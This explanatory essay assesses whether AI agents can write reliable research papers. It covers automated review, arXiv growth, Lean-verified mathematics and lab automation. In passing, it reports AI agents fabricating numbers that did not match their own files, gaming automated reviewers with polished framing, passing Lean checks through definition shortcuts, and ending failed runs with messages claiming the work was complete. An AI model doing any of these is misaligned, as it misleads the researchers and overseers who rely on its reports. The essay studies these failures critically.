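The drop in scores isn't due only to seeing the code, because the second group of reviewers also had stricter instructions, which were to reject any paper with invented references or numbers that didn't match the results. The same three agents wrote and reviewed the papers, which could bias the reviews in either direction. Nobody reviewed the human papers' code, so it's unclear how many of those papers would have failed.

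Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers meets the standard of a top conference. That is their own judgement, not a conference's, and the models date from the first half of 2026. I put more weight on the differences between agents. For three models available at the same time, 5%, 31% and 77% of papers didn't match the model's own files, so AI-written research doesn't inevitably contain fabrication.

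### Is judging easier than producing?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply them to confirm that they're right. If research works like this, an AI system that rarely writes a good paper could still recognise one, and developers could make up for a low success rate by generating many papers and filtering them.

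*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) gives some evidence that AI systems can find errors in papers. It describes a case in cryptography where models found subtle flaws in advanced proofs when people guided them through a strict procedure of challenging and correcting their own work. It also argues that AI reviewers will be necessary because human peer review can't handle the number of papers that AI makes possible.

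In the earlier example with five deserving papers out of 100, lowering the automated reviewer's false-positive rate from 52% to 5% would raise the share of accepted papers that are deserving from 8% to nearly half.

A proof is relatively easy to judge, though, because one wrong step is enough to refute it. An experimental paper can contain no false statements and still fail to answer its question. Checking it can also take as much work as writing it. A reviewer may have to train the networks again to find out whether a new training method improves accuracy by one percentage point.

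The shadow evaluations are a useful test of the argument because the agents received plenty of correct criticism. The reviewing helper's constant rejections prove little by themselves, but Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI reviews had also already raised many of the human experts' objections. In these two cases, the models were better at criticising a paper than at writing one.

The agents responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats, and the papers still failed. A caveat takes a minute to write and is a reasonable answer to the complaint that a claim is too broad, but it doesn't fix an experiment that used the wrong data. An agent that learns its data are unconvincing still has to think of a better experiment and perhaps abandon several days of work.

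Judging papers may well be easier than producing them, but filtering won't help if none of the system's drafts answers the question. ScientistTwo's filtering worked partly because its ideas succeeded fairly often, and partly because they were judged on an existing benchmark.

Automated checking seems most useful for definite questions, such as whether the number in a table matches the log or whether the code contains the method that the paper describes. In the alphaXiv experiment, 77 major criticisms overturned a study's main conclusion once an editor ran them as scripts. Whether a correct result deserves publication is a separate question. Zhang and colleagues found that both kinds of AI review treated honesty about negative results as a strength, while human reviewers would not have given credit for it.

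### Writing to please the reviewer

A system that revises its papers until an automated reviewer approves them will partly learn what that reviewer tends to approve, even if it doesn't try to exploit the reviewer.

Suppose a reviewer's score is a paper's real quality plus a random error, and both vary from draft to draft along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the system writes ten drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, that draft will score about 2.2 points above the average draft. Only about 1.1 points of that gap will come from better quality, and the rest will come from random error.

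Revising a draft in response to the score can be worse than choosing among drafts, because the system can directly increase the score's error. Zhang and colleagues found that the Stanford reviewer rewarded polished framing, ideas that sounded plausible but wouldn't work, and negative results that looked honest. A system could add more of each without running new experiments.

In ScientistTwo, this starts to matter around the second round of revision, which raised the system's acceptance rate with its own reviewer but not with the outside one. The outside rate fell by only about two papers out of 49, which could be chance, but the gains had stopped carrying over.

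Without the outside reviewer, the second round would have looked like a success. Developers can guard against this mistake by keeping one reviewer hidden from the system, though this works less well if both reviewers give higher scores for the same superficial features. It is harder to pass checks against the code just by improving the wording.

### How much checking is left for people?

If automated reviewers can't be trusted alone, people have to do the rest of the reviewing. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

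Someone who saves eight hours and spends three of them checking still gains five, so the survey doesn't show that checking cancels out the benefit. But the survey covered scientists' work with AI, and a whole paper by an agent probably takes more checking than a paragraph or a piece of code. Within weeks, Gusev and Bernal Neira's own agents produced notes, drafts and proofs that the pair estimate would take months to review. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They point out that journals assume an author has already checked the work, so if the author can't keep up, the reviewers become the first to check it.

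Preprints are increasing too. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, analysed monthly submissions to arXiv, which had grown by about 9% a year for three decades. They reached a record 40,363 in September 2026. Growth had already sped up after 2022, which Contaldi attributes to the expansion of computer science, particularly AI research. Submissions rose above trend again between December 2025 and February 2026, this time mostly because of other fields. Since December 2025, submissions outside computer science have run 17% above their earlier trend.

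Mathematics grew the most, from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. About two-thirds of that growth came from more authors posting papers rather than from a few people posting many. Single-author papers rose by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed matter physics between January–September 2025 and the same months of 2026.

This fits the idea that agents now help people finish papers alone. The break came soon after the release of models that could work by themselves for long periods, and it was larger in fields where researchers don't need lab equipment. Annual growth rose from 4% to 22% in theoretical particle physics, but fell from 14% to 11% in experimental particle physics.

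This evidence is still indirect, because Contaldi counted papers and authors but didn't identify which papers used AI or assess their quality. Some other change in early 2026 that affected theoretical fields could have produced the same pattern, although he doesn't know of one. In the one survey available, mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular coding agent, which doesn't fit the AI explanation well. The main AI categories on arXiv showed no break in 2026, so these figures provide little evidence about machine-written papers in machine learning.

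(An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 did the analysis and wrote the first draft of Contaldi's paper in under four hours. He estimates that the work would otherwise have taken him at least a week.)

Machine-learning conferences had a severe reviewing problem even before this. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. Raffel's blog post *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (2026) gives an unofficial figure of around 40,000 for 2026.

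ICLR's 2026 conference needed 18,054 reviewers to write 76,139 reviews, or about four each. A conference with 40,000 submissions and the same workload would need roughly 37,000 reviewers. Many reviewers already use a language model for at least part of the job. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram, an AI-detection company, found signs of AI use in more than half of the ICLR reviews. Pangram classified only 9% of the submitted papers as more than half AI text, though a detector can't tell whether a person or an AI system ran the experiments.

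Some venues have responded by limiting what people can submit. Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. The limit may not help much if the growth comes from many people submitting one or two papers each, and Contaldi found no visible reduction in the first three weeks. Transactions on Machine Learning Research has introduced annual quotas for authors. NeurIPS (2026) required position papers, which argue for a view, to be substantially human-written.

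Raffel suggests, half seriously, a journal in which AI reviews AI-written papers within minutes and charges a small fee to cover the cost. He thinks acceptance there could show that a paper meets the most basic requirements. NeurIPS is running a more cautious experiment for 2026, randomly assigning reviewers to work without a language model, with one they can use freely, or with one that has more structured guidance. A model won't help reviewers much in catching results that don't match a paper's own files unless it can also see the code.

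## Why are some parts of research, and some fields, easier to automate?

Automation tends to come sooner for work that has clear limits, gives quick feedback and produces something a program can score. This explains much of the record so far. Agents can improve a method on a fixed benchmark, but they often make poor choices when they have to design the benchmark themselves. It also helps explain why AI systems have advanced furthest in mathematics, while progress in laboratory science is still limited by the time experiments take. There are exceptions, and the most important ones also come from mathematics.

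### Three conditions

*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026), a technical report from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, names three conditions behind many recent successes of agents. Its example is AutoResearch, which tries to improve the training of a small language model.

1. Bounded domain. The agent edits a single file.
2. Short evaluation loops. Each training run lasts at most five minutes, so an agent can try nearly a hundred changes in eight hours.
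3. Automatic objective. A program measures how well the trained model predicts text that it hasn't seen.

All three are weaker in academic research. A researcher can take a project in any direction, a result's importance may become clear only years later, and no single number measures whether a paper is new, correct and useful. Abdelmoneum and colleagues warn that metrics of research quality are easy to game once people aim at them. Their own system therefore relies on criticism from other agents and on human judgement rather than maximising one score.

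Most stages of a paper contain some work that meets the conditions and some that doesn't:

| Stage | What a program can check quickly | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Whether public data exist | Whether the answer matters |
| Searching the literature | Whether a cited paper exists | Whether the search missed a key paper |
| Forming a hypothesis | Whether similar wording appears elsewhere | Whether the idea is promising |
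| Designing the study | Cost and number of runs | Whether the test would answer the question |
| Running it | Whether the code works, and its score | Whether a simplification changed the question |
| Analysing the results | Whether the numbers match the logs | Whether the conclusion follows |
| Writing | Length and format | Whether a reader can follow the argument |
| Checking | Whether a rerun gives the same output | Whether the result deserves publication |

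Running experiments on a computer is comparatively easy to automate because much of the work falls in the middle column. Little of the work of choosing a question does, which makes that step hard to automate and may be partly why human authors at Agents4Science did more of the early stages themselves.

### Two uses of a score

Developers use automatic scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to read the attempts, so developers can repeat this on a huge number of problems. Without such a program, they need human graders, who are slow, or another language model, whose scores the first model may learn to raise without doing better work.

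A score also helps when a trained model works on a new problem, because the system can generate many candidates and build on the best. Gusev and Bernal Neira point to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which found new mathematical constructions and algorithms this way. People still had to formulate the problems and supply an efficient way to score the answers.

Suppose an agent solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. If a program can recognise a correct solution, 50 independent attempts give a 92% chance of finding one. Without such a program, the researcher gets 50 answers, of which two or three are probably right, and has to work out which ones.

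Both uses depend on how quickly experiments run. In a week, a system can run about 2,000 five-minute experiments one after another.

Search needs a score for the problem at hand, but training can use scores from other problems. A model trained on thousands of checkable problems might therefore do well on one that has no score.

### How errors add up over eight stages

A system that is good at each stage may still often fail to get through all of them. If each of eight stages succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. At 90% per stage, it is 43%. If a researcher supplies the problem, the system has seven stages left and these figures rise to 70% and 48%.

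The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the system never recovers from one. The first assumption is probably too pessimistic. If it is hard to design a study of a problem, it may also be hard to analyse the results, so errors will tend to occur in the same papers, leaving more papers with none.

Recovering from failures can matter even more. If a system with a 90% success rate notices and repairs half of its failures at each stage, its success rate per stage rises to 95% and its overall rate from 43% to 66%. But the system has to notice a failure before it can repair it. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 benchmark of 97 complete scientific workflows, of which the best configurations finished 20. Among the failed runs in Claude Code, which was tested with ten different models, three quarters ended with a message saying that the work was complete.

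Equal success rates are unrealistic too. If seven stages succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 30% of the time, the overall rate is 28%, and perfecting the seven good stages would raise it only to 30%. The shadow evaluations resemble this case more than a uniform 90% success rate. The agents overcame nearly every technical obstacle but failed at choosing evidence, so better engineering would probably have improved those papers little.

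### Mathematics: 722 manuscripts

Mathematics meets the three conditions unusually well. A conjecture is a definite statement, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check each step of a proof written as code, so no one has to trust the proof's author.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company had posed about 4,000 problems and released no data on which ones the model failed to solve. The 372 families would amount to about 9% of the problems posed, but the true solve rate may be higher, because International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written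 Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough.

OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, would treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

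At release, 127 of the 372 results came with Lean proofs. By late November, about 42% of the main results had them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

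Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day, because a sign error had invalidated one argument and two papers that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Those 17 are a small share of the 722 manuscripts, but they reflect only the errors found almost immediately. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field. He found seven relevant, and Lean had verified one.

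### Two results about the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, is about the complex numbers at which the zeta function equals zero. Complex numbers have a real part and an imaginary part, and the hypothesis is that all the "nontrivial" zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would put them on a single line. AI systems have produced two different partial results about these zeros.

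Anthropic reported the first in August 2026. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's account, a staff member with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. The model didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from a previous best of about 42%. It generated over 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty helper agents and wrote about 31 million tokens.

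The proof is one of the better-checked results by an AI system. Mathematicians afterwards read and condensed the argument, and reviewers looked for specific gaps. The proof now has a Lean version, and an independent proof by a different method later gave the same bounds.

The second came with OpenAI's October release, and claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This would not show how many zeros are on the line, but it would exclude them from a region where nobody could previously rule them out. The result was one of the exceptions to the single-prompt procedure, and people edited the write-up for readability, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Mathematicians had not confirmed the result when the manuscripts came out.

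### What Lean does and doesn't check

A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement is the one the paper claims to prove. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a case in which Lean accepted a statement about a class of objects that turned out to contain only the zero function, so the statement was trivially true. In a 2026 research swarm, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition.

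The same gap appears in OpenAI's best-known results. In September, the company announced a proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code probably contains a different solution from the one in the paper. In November, OpenAI claimed that the exponent for matrix multiplication, which determines how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the Lean proof covers only calculations without division, but the manuscript's claim is broader.

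Comparing a formal statement with the intended claim is still far less work than checking a long proof by hand. For example, OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. Five outside physicists checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

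Mathematics is also getting easier to check automatically. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a paper from Meta in May that claimed to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into formal proofs was full of errors. In September, a group of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that it worked. By November, Anthropic said that the same task would take 30 hours. Whether a field has a good automatic score can therefore change, and other fields may be able to build better ones.

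Lean can't yet score every problem equally well. The research organisation Epoch AI, which uses Lean to test models on open problems, describes an 18-page paper that could cite a deep earlier result, while the Lean version had to derive it from first principles because Lean's standard library didn't contain it.

### Why many mathematicians object

Many of the objections have little to do with whether the proofs are correct. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter that more than 8,000 colleagues have since signed. According to Hindustan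 Times, they worry that companies use open problems to test models and may close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

A proof can show that a theorem is true even if nobody can read it. But mathematicians often want a proof for its method, which they can use elsewhere, and they can't get that from a Lean certificate. The forecast therefore has to distinguish correct results from good papers, since many of the October manuscripts may contain correct results without being good papers. OpenAI calls them raw research data and says it will improve the exposition and citations in future releases.

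Crediting earlier work is another problem. OpenAI released ten earlier results in August. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model generated the mathematical arguments and that staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Lean would not catch this because it checks whether a proof is valid, not where its ideas came from.

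### Theory without a fixed problem

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their agent swarms neither a fixed problem nor a program to score their work, which makes their study a harder test of the explanation. They prompted the agents to seek important, original and correct results, have a fresh agent review each one, and not stop just because a result was publishable. Where possible, the agents had to prove their claims formally or confirm them by an independent computation.

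Within weeks, the agents had material for 45 potential papers across five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Of these, 22 were complete drafts, and the rest were notes or parts of a longer summary. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, but the pair estimate that the first four weeks of usage would have cost more than $15,000 at the providers' metered prices. Turning results into papers seems to have taken more computing than finding them, partly because five fresh reviewers checked every stage of the writing.

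Some of the claims are substantial. One draft claims to disprove a published conjecture about a way of simplifying hard optimisation problems, and its main result has a Lean proof. Most of the claims are smaller steps, such as replacing a general bound with a sharper one for particular cases.

The quality of the output is still mostly unknown. Gusev and Bernal Neira had reviewed only part of it and had not yet checked whether the Lean statements match what the drafts claim. They expect the drafts to fare about as well as a batch of human submissions. A semi-autonomous screening of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which they also cite, is a reason for caution. It flagged 212 candidate solutions, of which reviewers graded 200. They found 63 correct and 13 meaningful, and most of those were rediscoveries.

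Of the 45 potential papers, 37 are in the two areas of optimisation, where most claims are theorems and an agent can check many of them by proof or exact calculation. The other eight are in thermodynamics, transport and aggregation. We would expect this split from the three conditions, but optimisation is also the pair's field, and they may have run the agents on it for longer.

The experiment suggests that agents can manage without a score designed for the problem, at least in theoretical fields where they can check individual steps. Abdelmoneum and colleagues reported in March that turning a strong human idea into a solid paper on machine-learning theory often took them around a thousand prompts. Newer models produce drafts in neighbouring fields with no scientific guidance. The comparison is loose, though, because Abdelmoneum and colleagues counted the prompts needed to reach a standard,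 and no one has yet judged most of the swarm's drafts against one.

### Data analysis: quick tests without a safe score

A fixed dataset also limits what a system can do, and a statistical test takes seconds. Data analysis therefore meets the first two conditions, but the third is harder to meet.

Statistical significance is a bad score for a system to maximise, even though it is the obvious choice. If a system runs 20 independent tests for relationships that don't exist, using the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. A system that searches for the most significant results will therefore find many that aren't true.

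*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes how data-to-paper deals with some of these problems. The system explores a dataset, states a hypothesis, writes a plan and the analysis code, interprets the output and drafts the paper. Other model calls and fixed rules check the intermediate steps. Numbers in the draft link to the code behind them, so a reader can trace a result without rerunning the whole study.

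For simple research goals, the fully automatic version reproduced the findings of published papers without major errors in about 80–90% of runs. For more complex goals, human guidance became important for accuracy. These results come from 2023 and 2024 models, so the rates are out of date. The chain calculation predicts a drop with complexity, though harder steps could also cause it.

Results from Kosmos, the autonomous system from Edison Scientific that wrote the overconfident report on inflammatory diseases, suggest that interpretation is harder to automate than data analysis or literature review. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from the system's reports. The scientists judged about 86% of the statements based on data analysis accurate, and 82% of those based on the literature, but only 58% of those that combined evidence into an interpretation.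 A reader can rerun an analysis or look up a paper, but has no equally direct check for an interpretation.

Scores on well-defined data tasks have since risen quickly. Terminal-Bench Science contains 70 tasks from real research workflows, such as analysing data, running simulations and fitting models. Gusev and Bernal Neira report scores of 10% for Claude Opus 4.8, 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 53% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 65% for GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark's team measured the first two scores, and the models' developers reported the other two.

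### Laboratory science: someone still has to run the experiment

An AI system can propose a hypothesis in minutes, but testing it in a laboratory can take weeks because cells need time to grow. Suppose a project takes 14 weeks, 10 of them for experiments. If an AI system did everything else instantly, the project would still take 10 weeks, making it only 1.4 times faster.

Google's AI co-scientist tries to make good use of a few experiments by filtering hypotheses first. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes agents that generate and criticise hypotheses and compare them in a tournament, which gives each one a rating like a chess player's. In one test, the system suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose some of these for laboratory tests, and several inhibited cancer cells.

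The tournament substitutes for the missing automatic score, and it shares the weaknesses of other language-model judges. The evidence for the suggestions came from the laboratory tests. Those tests used cells, and a drug that works on cells in a dish often fails in patients.

FutureHouse's system Robin also analysed the results and chose the next experiment. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs to test. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and requested a further experiment. It then identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a promising candidate. Robin produced the hypotheses, analyses and main figures, but people did all the laboratory work.

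Gusev and Bernal Neira note that robotic "self-driving laboratories" choose and run physical experiments, but only towards a stated objective, with purpose-built equipment and within a narrow range of options. People have to set up all three before the robots can work.

A robot laboratory also needs a reliable way to tell whether an experiment worked. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, originally reported that their A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the patterns and concluded that the work had not produced any new materials. They blamed much of this on the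 automated analysis. When that analysis is unreliable, running experiments faster can also produce mistakes faster.

The swarm experiment shows that research is harder to automate when it needs a laboratory. In catalysis, the study of substances that speed up chemical reactions, Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents screened over thirty directions and proposed eight experimental programmes, but nobody has run any of the experiments. The same procedure produced drafts with proofs in optimisation.

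### Problems that fell without a running score

Agents have solved quite a few open problems in mathematics, although these problems usually have no score for partial progress. A wrong proof that is one step from success may look no better than a hopeless one. This suggests that agents don't need a score to guide them on each problem.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI said the model was a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. Independent mathematicians verified the proof. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports that a different model, GPT-5.5 Pro, later reproduced the result by itself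 in eight attempts.

The way the models were trained could reconcile these results with the explanation. A model that has practised on many problems with checkable answers may have learned to judge its own reasoning, and can then use this skill where no program can check the answer. That seems plausible, but OpenAI has published too little about how it trained the models for outsiders to test it. If it is right, the three conditions limit what models can practise more than what they can eventually do. Models might then develop better judgement about experiments by practising on other tasks, even if no one finds a way to score a whole paper.

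The conditions aren't enough by themselves either, because even a fast, perfect checker is of little use if none of the candidates is right. The other half of the Yang–Mills problem, called the mass gap, is also a definite mathematical statement, and a computer could check a proof of it. But the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". The model had decades-old techniques to build on when it proved that the theory exists, and he doesn't think the mass gap offers anything similar.

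Investment may also explain part of the pattern. AI companies have put a great deal of effort into mathematics, and the Navier–Stokes run alone used about ten thousand agents for 88 hours. Ecology, for example, has had no comparable effort. The effect of investment is hard to separate from the effect of checkable answers, because companies probably chose mathematics partly for that reason.

### A correct proof can still go unnoticed

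Formal checking doesn't show whether a result matters. OpenAI's November manuscript on matrix multiplication also contained a claim that the company hadn't announced, about how many logic gates a circuit needs to tell whether a list contains duplicates. For this and similar problems, researchers had only proved that the number of gates in a general circuit must grow at least in proportion to the length of the list. The manuscript claims that it must grow faster.

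Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University found this while reading the paper. Williams called the problem "almost a black hole for research from the early 1970s" (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*). Zamir thinks the claim may matter more than the matrix result, and perhaps more than anything OpenAI's models had solved before (Infobae, *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática*, 2026).

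The claim may be wrong. Lean has not fully verified it, and a separate preprint from 4 December has not been peer reviewed. If it is right, the model produced a major theorem as one step in another proof, and OpenAI apparently published it without noticing. Lean can check such a theorem once someone states it separately, but two outside experts had to read a long, difficult manuscript to see that it was worth stating.

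## What do forecasts say about 2027, and how are they doing?

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI systems improve on tests with fixed scoring. Their record on research papers is harder to judge, partly because the answers to public forecasting questions about AI-written papers also depend on what journals and conferences will allow. None of the main forecasts is exactly about whether a researcher could give an AI system a problem and get back a reliable paper.

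### Will a conference publish a paper with an AI author?

Metaculus is a website that combines people's predictions. In early June 2026, 118 forecasters there together gave a 63% chance that a paper with an AI as an author would be published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR before 2028 (*Will a paper with an AI as an author be published*).

A similar question for 2025 on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events, resolved "No". For a "Yes", *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025?* (2025) required one of the same three conferences to publish a paper that "lists an AI as an author". Preprints didn't count.

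The result under a rule like this depends on what conferences permit as well as what AI systems can do. Most venues don't accept an AI as an author. A paper wouldn't count if a system did all the research and a person put her own name on it, but it would count if people did nearly all the work and a conference let them list a chatbot as a coauthor.

The chance of a "Yes" is therefore roughly

*(chance that a conference lets an AI be listed) × (chance that such a paper then gets in)*

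For the product to be 63%, each chance must be at least 63%. Someone who is 90% sure about the second must put the first at 70%, which seems high given the current rules. The forecasters may have expected the rules to change, or they may have read the question more loosely than Kalshi's rule allows. Time is also short, because if the conferences keep to their usual calendar, ICLR 2027 has already closed for submissions and only the ICML and NeurIPS deadlines remain.

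Metaculus' question *When will an AI-written paper first get published* covers the top 50 journals in the Scimago ranking. It is closer to the forecast because it concerns who wrote the paper rather than whose name is on it. In June 2026, the median answer from 23 forecasters was 12 November 2027, with a quarter of the probability before August 2026 and another quarter after May 2030. In January 2025, the median had been 29 June 2029, so the median wait fell from about four and a half years to less than a year and a half. But only 22 people had answered by January 2025, so a few forecasters changing their answers could account for much of the shift.

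Metaculus also has a question on when *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in the field, will list a computer as an author. In June, 32 forecasters gave a median date of 27 December 2028. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts four months later, so that date is probably out of date as a forecast of AI ability. It may still be reasonable as a forecast of when a journal will credit a computer as an author.

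### What AI researchers expected in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues estimated when AI would be able to do certain tasks. Each researcher estimated this for four of 39 tasks, which gave about 250 answers per task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to.

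The respondents gave 33 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. They expected a milestone labelled "ML paper" to take longer than most, along with wiring a house, solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, and proving publishable theorems. They expected AI to replicate a machine-learning paper sooner.

Some of these milestones now look closer than the respondents expected, and some look already reached. The respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could fine-tune a language model by itself by 2028, and agents were doing this in PostTrainBench by March 2026. That isn't necessarily a forecasting error, since a 50% chance by 2028 is quite compatible with it happening in 2026.

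The theorem milestone is harder to settle. It requires a system to prove theorems publishable in top journals "routinely and autonomously", and to come up with the theorems too. OpenAI's October manuscripts may meet much of the proving requirement if the proofs are correct, but people posed the problems.

The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Those tasks include writing research papers, so a consistent respondent should give AI-written papers at least the same chance by 2027.

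However, the answers depended heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year when the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance by particular years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. The same survey gave a 50% chance of full automation of all jobs only by 2116, although being able to do every task would seem to imply being able to do every job. The combined date for every task had also moved 13 years earlier since 2022. A survey this sensitive can show that researchers' expectations have shifted, but it is little help in predicting whether something will happen in 2027 or 2030.

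### Forecasts of test scores

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have very good records in forecasting competitions. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from November and December 2025. Panelists predicted the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

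GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this score represented five of 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so progress across the field looked less dramatic than the jump in the best score. Still, the forecast for 2026 was already wrong. The institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

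Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a measure that matters more for long research projects. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR measures horizons mostly with software tasks. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, the panel gave these median forecasts:

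| Group | Longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | When the horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

METR updated its results on 8 May, before the survey closed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's end-of-year forecast and was close to the other two forecasts.

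The experts' date of 2030 also implies that progress will slow considerably. Going from 1.5 hours to 8 hours takes about 2.4 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the slowest of the commonly quoted rates, AI would reach 8 hours around September 2027. The experts' recent record on benchmarks is a reason to doubt the slowdown, though they may have good grounds for expecting it.

The same panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is much later, but AGI is a far more demanding milestone, so the forecast does not rule out good AI-written machine-learning papers in 2027. To qualify as AGI, a system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened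 before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it did.

### OpenAI's research intern

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines for the company to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that by its own measurements it met the first deadline. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

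OpenAI doesn't describe a test that the system had to pass. Its evidence is mostly about how its staff use agents:

- By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked.
- The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, although OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025.
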